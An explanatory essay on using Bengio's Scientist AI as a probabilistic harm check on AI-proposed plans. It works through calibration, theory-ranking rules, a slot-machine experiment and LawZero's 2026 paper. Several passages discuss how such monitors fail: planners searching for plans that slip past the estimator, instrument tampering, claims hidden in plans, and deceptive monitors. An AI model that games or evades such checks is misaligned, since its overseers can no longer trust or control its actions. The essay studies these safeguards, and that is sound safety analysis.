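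The owners have to trust the forecaster's estimate of the chance that a plan does harm. A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 1 in 100 of the plans it gives a 1% chance of harm turn out to be harmful. If the owners follow only plans that a calibrated forecaster puts below 1%, then on average fewer than 1 in 100 of those plans will do harm, even if the owners understand none of them.

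### Averaging over theories

Bengio proposes using Scientist AI to estimate the probability that a plan does harm. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), a talk about controlling AI agents, he pointed out that a system can predict whether a proposed action will hurt people without being an agent itself. He compared the untrusted agent to a prisoner who may be deceptive, and the checking system to a guard who holds the keys and must be honest. An oracle's plan is also a proposed action, so the same check applies to it.

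Scientist AI estimates the probability that a plan does harm by averaging over its weighted theories, as it does when answering other questions. The check blocks the plan if this estimate exceeds the limit.

Suppose an oracle proposes releasing a microbe that eats plastic waste in the ocean. The harm would be that the microbe destroys plastics that people depend on, such as water pipes and hospital equipment. Three theories fit the data to different degrees. In the sea theory, the microbe can't survive outside salt water. In the river theory, it sometimes spreads upstream. In the land theory, it thrives almost anywhere.

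| Theory | Weight | Probability that the plan does harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| River | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| Land | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

The last column adds up to 0.0144, so the harm estimate is 1.44%, and a 1% limit blocks the plan. The land theory has a hundredth of the weight but accounts for more than 60% of the estimate.

If the system had never considered the land theory, the other two theories would share all the weight, about 0.909 and 0.091. The estimate would fall to about 0.55%, the plan would pass, and the owners could not tell from the estimate that a theory was missing.

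### Taking the worst plausible theory

An average can also understate the danger when the system considers the true theory unlikely. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an estimate that would be too high rather than too low. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows who. If all the theories fit the evidence equally well, a cautious chair would use the highest estimate of harm, because the correct member's estimate cannot exceed it. If some theories fit better than others, the chair can ignore the members whose theories are implausible enough.

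Their rule for deciding which theories to keep is as follows.

1. Rank the theories by weight, given the evidence so far.
2. Keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Use the highest probability of harm under any theory on the list.

If α is 5%, the list in the microbe example includes the sea theory and the river theory, since the river theory has about 9% of their combined weight of 0.99. The land theory has only 1% of the total weight, so it is excluded and the harm estimate is 5%. If α is 1%, the land theory just qualifies and the estimate rises to 90%. (Comparing each weight only with that of the leading theory gives the same estimates.) The designers' choice of α therefore changes the estimate from 5% to 90% with the same evidence and the same plan.

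Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (the true theory's weight before any evidence),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the list at every moment. Whenever it is on the list, the true probability of harm is no higher than the estimate.

The proof treats one divided by the true theory's weight as the price of a share. If the true theory gives the correct probabilities for the evidence, new evidence never raises this price on average, though bad luck can raise it for a while. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value, a buyer could plan to sell at that price and expect a profit, which is impossible when the price never rises on average. So the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below a twentieth of its starting value is at most 5%. The argument works even if each observation depends on earlier ones,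 as it does when a system's own actions affect what it observes.

A simpler rule applies when observations are independent. It picks the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the estimate. In the microbe example this is the land theory, so the estimate is again 90%. After enough data the estimate is never too low, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

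With α = 1% and 95% confidence, the guarantee for the ranked list holds only if the true theory started with a weight above 20%. Scientist AI gives long theories tiny starting weights. If the true theory started at one in a billion, α would have to be below one in 20 billion. The list would then include a great many far-fetched theories, and some of them would probably predict disaster from almost any plan. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has the same difficulty with catastrophes that take long to describe. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this excess caution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

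### The exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has, but a hidden list determines which features add to an arm's average payout. The agent starts out treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and learns from each payout. It favours arms that it expects to pay well, but if a single payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The researchers meant this to resemble cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

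Each game lasted at most 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting. They compared the simpler rule, the ranked list, the plain average and a cheating check that used the true list of features.

The plain average prevented all explosions when the limit was low, but the machine exploded often when the limit was higher. With α close to 0, the ranked list blocked nearly every pull, so there were few explosions and little payout. The simpler rule was about as strict. With α close to 1, the ranked list rarely blocked a pull, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the plain average, sometimes slightly better or worse. For arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, high values of α usually gave estimates that were too low.

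The true theory starts with a probability of 1/1,024 in this game, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence only at very strict settings, with α below about 0.00005. The ranked list did not clearly beat the plain average in the settings where the agent could still earn much. The game was also a toy problem in which the true theory was always among those considered.

With a limit of 10% per pull, even the check that used the true explosion probabilities often let the machine explode. If every pull has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A limit on the risk of each step can therefore allow a much higher risk over a whole project.

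### When the true theory is missing

The theorems require the true theory to have some weight at the start. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise with an example like this one. A system considers only two theories of a fair coin, that it lands heads 70% of the time or that it lands heads 30% of the time. Ten more heads than tails in 100 tosses would be unremarkable, but it would make the system favour the 70% theory by almost 5,000 to 1. Later tosses will eventually make the system almost as sure of the 30% theory, and it will keep swinging between the two forever.

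Bengio and colleagues argued in 2026 that Scientist AI gives no known scientific model a weight of zero, because its theories can be computer programs of any length and every known model can be written as one. The system can therefore express the true theory, but it may never consider it. No computer can go through all possible programs, so Scientist AI relies on its Explainer to suggest theories. If the Explainer never suggests that the microbe might live on land, that theory has no effect on the estimate.

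According to the 2024 paper, if the true theory is not among those considered, the weight also moves to the theories that come closest to it in predicting the data. That often helps. For example, engineers build safe bridges with Newton's physics even though it is not exactly true. But the theory that best predicts the data may be wrong about a plan that differs from anything in the data, as the chemistry of 1930 was about chlorofluorocarbons.

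Caution about the theories on the list also gives some protection against theories missing from it. If the land theory is missing from the microbe example, the average probability of harm is 0.55% and the plan passes, but the ranked list with α = 5% still blocks it because the river theory predicts harm with probability 5%. This works only because another theory happened to predict some harm.

### Who decides what counts as harm

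A check can estimate only the harm its designers define. The 2026 paper concedes that defining harm well enough to "stand up to optimization pressure" would arguably already solve the alignment problem. Defining harm is hardest when something searches for plans that satisfy only the letter of the definition.

Bengio and colleagues answer that the definition does not have to be perfect. It affects only the check, so training never rewards the predictor for exploiting a gap in it. Designers can write the definition in ordinary language, and the predictor can weigh several readings. Suppose the definition mentions "serious harm to public health", and the predictor assigns 95% probability to a narrow reading under which a plan has a 0.2% chance of doing harm, and 5% to a broad reading under which the chance is 30%. The estimate is then about 1.7%, so a 1% limit blocks the plan even though the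 narrow reading is much more likely.

This works better for vague words than for omissions. If nobody mentions damage to plastic, even the broadest reading of "public health" may not cover the pipes.

A system can also draw the wrong conclusion about harm from its data. The 2024 paper compares two theories that differ only in what one signal means. In one, the signal means that harm has happened, and in the other, that instruments have recorded harm. While the instruments work, both theories predict the same data. If someone tampers with the instruments, the theory about recordings predicts the data better and gains weight, although the owners care about the harm itself. The SmartVault's designers face a similar problem with a system that reports what people would believe.

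A small α helps here. Both theories stay on the list as long as the instruments have never failed, and if tampering counts as harm under the theory about real harm, the check can block the first attempt at it. The designers therefore don't need an example of tampering for the system to learn from, which is one of the better features of the approach.

### Plans unlike any before

People can test calibration only on cases whose outcomes they learn, and a forecaster can be almost perfectly calibrated overall while being badly wrong about the plans that matter most. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 10,000 ordinary plans a 1% chance of harm, and about 100 of them do harm. If 10 of those plans had instead been unlike anything before, and half of the 10 did harm, the expected total would rise only to about 105, a difference well within the range of chance.

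Defenders reply that a system that reasons from theories can do better than one that relies on similar cases. The physicists who ruled out the possibility that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere had no similar cases to rely on. Scientist AI's design requires the same causal laws to hold in the future as in the past, so everything the system has learned about chemistry also applies to a new microbe. When its theories disagree about a new case, its estimate of the probability of harm rises or it withholds its answer.

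The 2026 paper proves that if a predictor gets ever closer to the ideal Bayesian answer as it trains, the share of questions on which it is confident but the ideal answer is not shrinks towards zero. Because this share is taken over all the questions people ask, a trained system may still be overconfident on rare ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare it to established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions. They also measure safety against the ideal answer given the data, which misses any hazard that the data contain no sign of.

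In *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critic raised a more basic objection, that no system can learn what causes what without acting. A correlation fits several explanations, and the usual way to choose among them is to change one variable and see how the other responds. A commenter replied that some assumptions about causes are easy to make, such as that causes come before their effects, and that the system could also learn from how people use causal language. The critic answered that this would only index knowledge people already have.

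Astronomers know a great deal about stars they cannot touch, so the critic goes too far in calling it impossible to understand the world without acting. Scientist AI could also learn from records of other people's experiments. But the objection does apply to a plan to stop every rival, because there are no records of anyone trying anything comparable.

### Searching for a plan that passes

A harm estimate is least reliable when a planner searches for plans that score well on it, because the search finds the estimator's mistakes. Suppose a check based on the estimate wrongly passes one dangerous plan in a million. If the planner submits a million different dangerous plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. Bengio and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They note that neural networks are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them, and ask how to make sure that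 the agent proposing the actions has not learned to find loopholes in the estimator.

Owners could limit the number of attempts. With 100 submissions instead of a million, the chance in the same example is about 1 in 10,000. The limit helps only if the planner cannot test plans against a copy of the check, and a planner that predicts well enough may be able to anticipate the check's responses.

Another defence is that the predictor has no stake in the outcome and so no reason to help the planner. In his talk Bengio warned that the monitors developers use today are weak and that powerful agents will eventually get past them, while a monitor as strong as the agents might itself be deceptive. An honest and equally capable predictor would avoid both problems. Scientist AI would also treat a sentence such as "this plan is safe", hidden in the plan, as a claim by its writer rather than a fact or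 an instruction. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection, but their proof does not cover deliberately deceptive questions. They also suggest separately estimating the predictor's error and making the check stricter where the predictor is less reliable.

None of these measures helps if the predictor has overlooked a danger, because a planner that keeps proposing strong plans can, without deceiving anyone, propose one that carries that danger.

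### What LawZero has published since

The 2026 paper changes the check itself. Instead of comparing the probability of harm with a fixed limit, the system compares the risk if it releases an answer with the risk if it withholds it:

change in risk = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). The system withholds the answer if the change reaches a limit, also written α but unrelated to the α for ranking theories. Suppose the harm estimate for the microbe plan is 1.44% if the owners see the plan and 0.1% if they don't. The odds of harm go up by a factor of about 14.6, and the change is about 2.7.

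Small increases can add up over many answers. If the limit is 0.1 and the system releases 50 answers that each raise the figure by slightly less than the limit, the total can approach 5, which multiplies the odds by almost 150. A risk of 1 in 10,000 would become about 1.5%. The paper sets a separate limit for the whole series but leaves the designers to show that the check on each answer keeps the total below it.

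The main theorem concerns a different worry, that training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a way that lets a catastrophe through. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how far they are from the ideal answer, and prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The theorem follows easily from the definitions, so the case for safety depends on whether both numbers are small.

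The argument that R is small concerns harms that require many mistakes in combination. For example, a chatbot could gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the check wrongly passed 100 crucial messages to each. If one predictor in 100 makes any particular mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

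A plan to stop every rival may not fit this pattern. The owners ask for a single plan, so one wrong estimate from the check may be enough to cause the harm. With one mistake instead of 10,000, the same calculation gives a share of 1 in 100. The paper limits its argument to harms that need either many errors or very large ones, and an error that turns a 50% risk into an estimate below 1% is large. For this kind of plan, the argument needs to show that such errors are rare enough among predictors that otherwise do well.

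Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could train many predictors and look for dangerous ones. This might show that an estimate of R is too low, but it could not confirm that the estimate is correct. The paper reports no experiments but proposes several, such as checking whether the predictor gives the same answers to rephrased or translated questions, and whether it distinguishes "x is true" from "someone claimed x".

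### Turning the predictor into an agent

In April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin, an interviewer for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that LawZero's next step after the guardrail would be an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees. The agent would use the honest predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose its actions based on those estimates. Bengio said the mathematics he had used for the predictor could be reused, with a modified form of training, to give the agent the same guarantees.

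The paper that followed in July does not prove this. It leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work, so the claim depends on Bengio's description. Asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal is also a planning question, so the system would select among actions by their expected results. Including safety in the ranking is an improvement, because an action that scores well on the user's goal but badly on safety would no longer be chosen. But the chosen action may still be one whose safety the predictor overestimates, and the same predictor would supply both the ranking and the check.

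Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late because the leading models improve so quickly and cost so much to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors, while a frontier model would cost billions. Wiblin was also sceptical of Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, since companies would then presumably be investing in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to what they already had. His reply explains the lack of investment reasonably well but is not evidence that the system would be more capable.

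*AI Safety* (2026) supports using the predictor to anticipate risk, and says developers should connect it to independent verification and operational controls over the whole system. This seems sensible for software, where the controls might include undoing a bad change, but people may not be able to undo an act that stops every rival.

### Whether a plan to stop rivals would pass

With a fixed limit, the check would almost certainly block a plan to stop every rival. Theories of how governments, companies and armies would react differ widely, and at least one plausible theory will probably predict a war or a failure of the device, which is enough to block the plan under the ranked list. In his 2025 talk, Bengio gave the example of engineering the climate, which people avoid because their models are not good enough to ensure it would do more good than harm. A plan to close every AI laboratory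 in the world by force would have little chance of passing by that standard.

The definition of harm might give an even earlier reason to reject a plan to stop everybody else from building AI. The 2026 paper's examples of harmful events include a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor beyond a set threshold. An owner who could carry out this plan would probably exceed any reasonable threshold. Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks such a concentration of power is even more likely than an unintended loss of control. Designers who disagreed could leave such concentration out of the definition, but the check would then give no warning about it.

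The 2026 rule could allow the plan, because it compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. Suppose the harm is a catastrophe from any cause, and the predictor gives it a probability of 20% if rivals continue and 5% if the owners carry out the plan. The plan passes because it lowers the risk. A plan with a 40% chance of catastrophe would also pass if the chance without it were 50%. Someone who accepted both numbers might reasonably go ahead, but if the predictor overestimated the danger from rivals, the rule would allow reckless plans.

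Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the safer choice, and say that the limit needs separate analysis when doing nothing is risky. Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act starts from the belief that doing nothing is very risky.

Preparing for the worst case under any plausible theory doesn't settle whether to act or wait. Suppose one plausible theory gives a 90% chance that rivals will destroy the world unless someone stops them, and another gives a 60% chance that trying to stop them starts a nuclear war. Acting and waiting then both have a terrible worst case. A check applied only to proposed actions would block the attempt to stop the rivals without assessing the risk of waiting.

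Plans for smaller steps, such as a treaty that begins with a few inspections, are much more likely to pass, because arms control offers precedents for the estimate. Bengio favours this route, and proposed to Wiblin that a group of countries commit to developing advanced AI safely, sharing its benefits and never using it to dominate others. A harm estimate could help such a group compare draft terms, but it could not make the rivals sign, which is why the owners asked for a plan.
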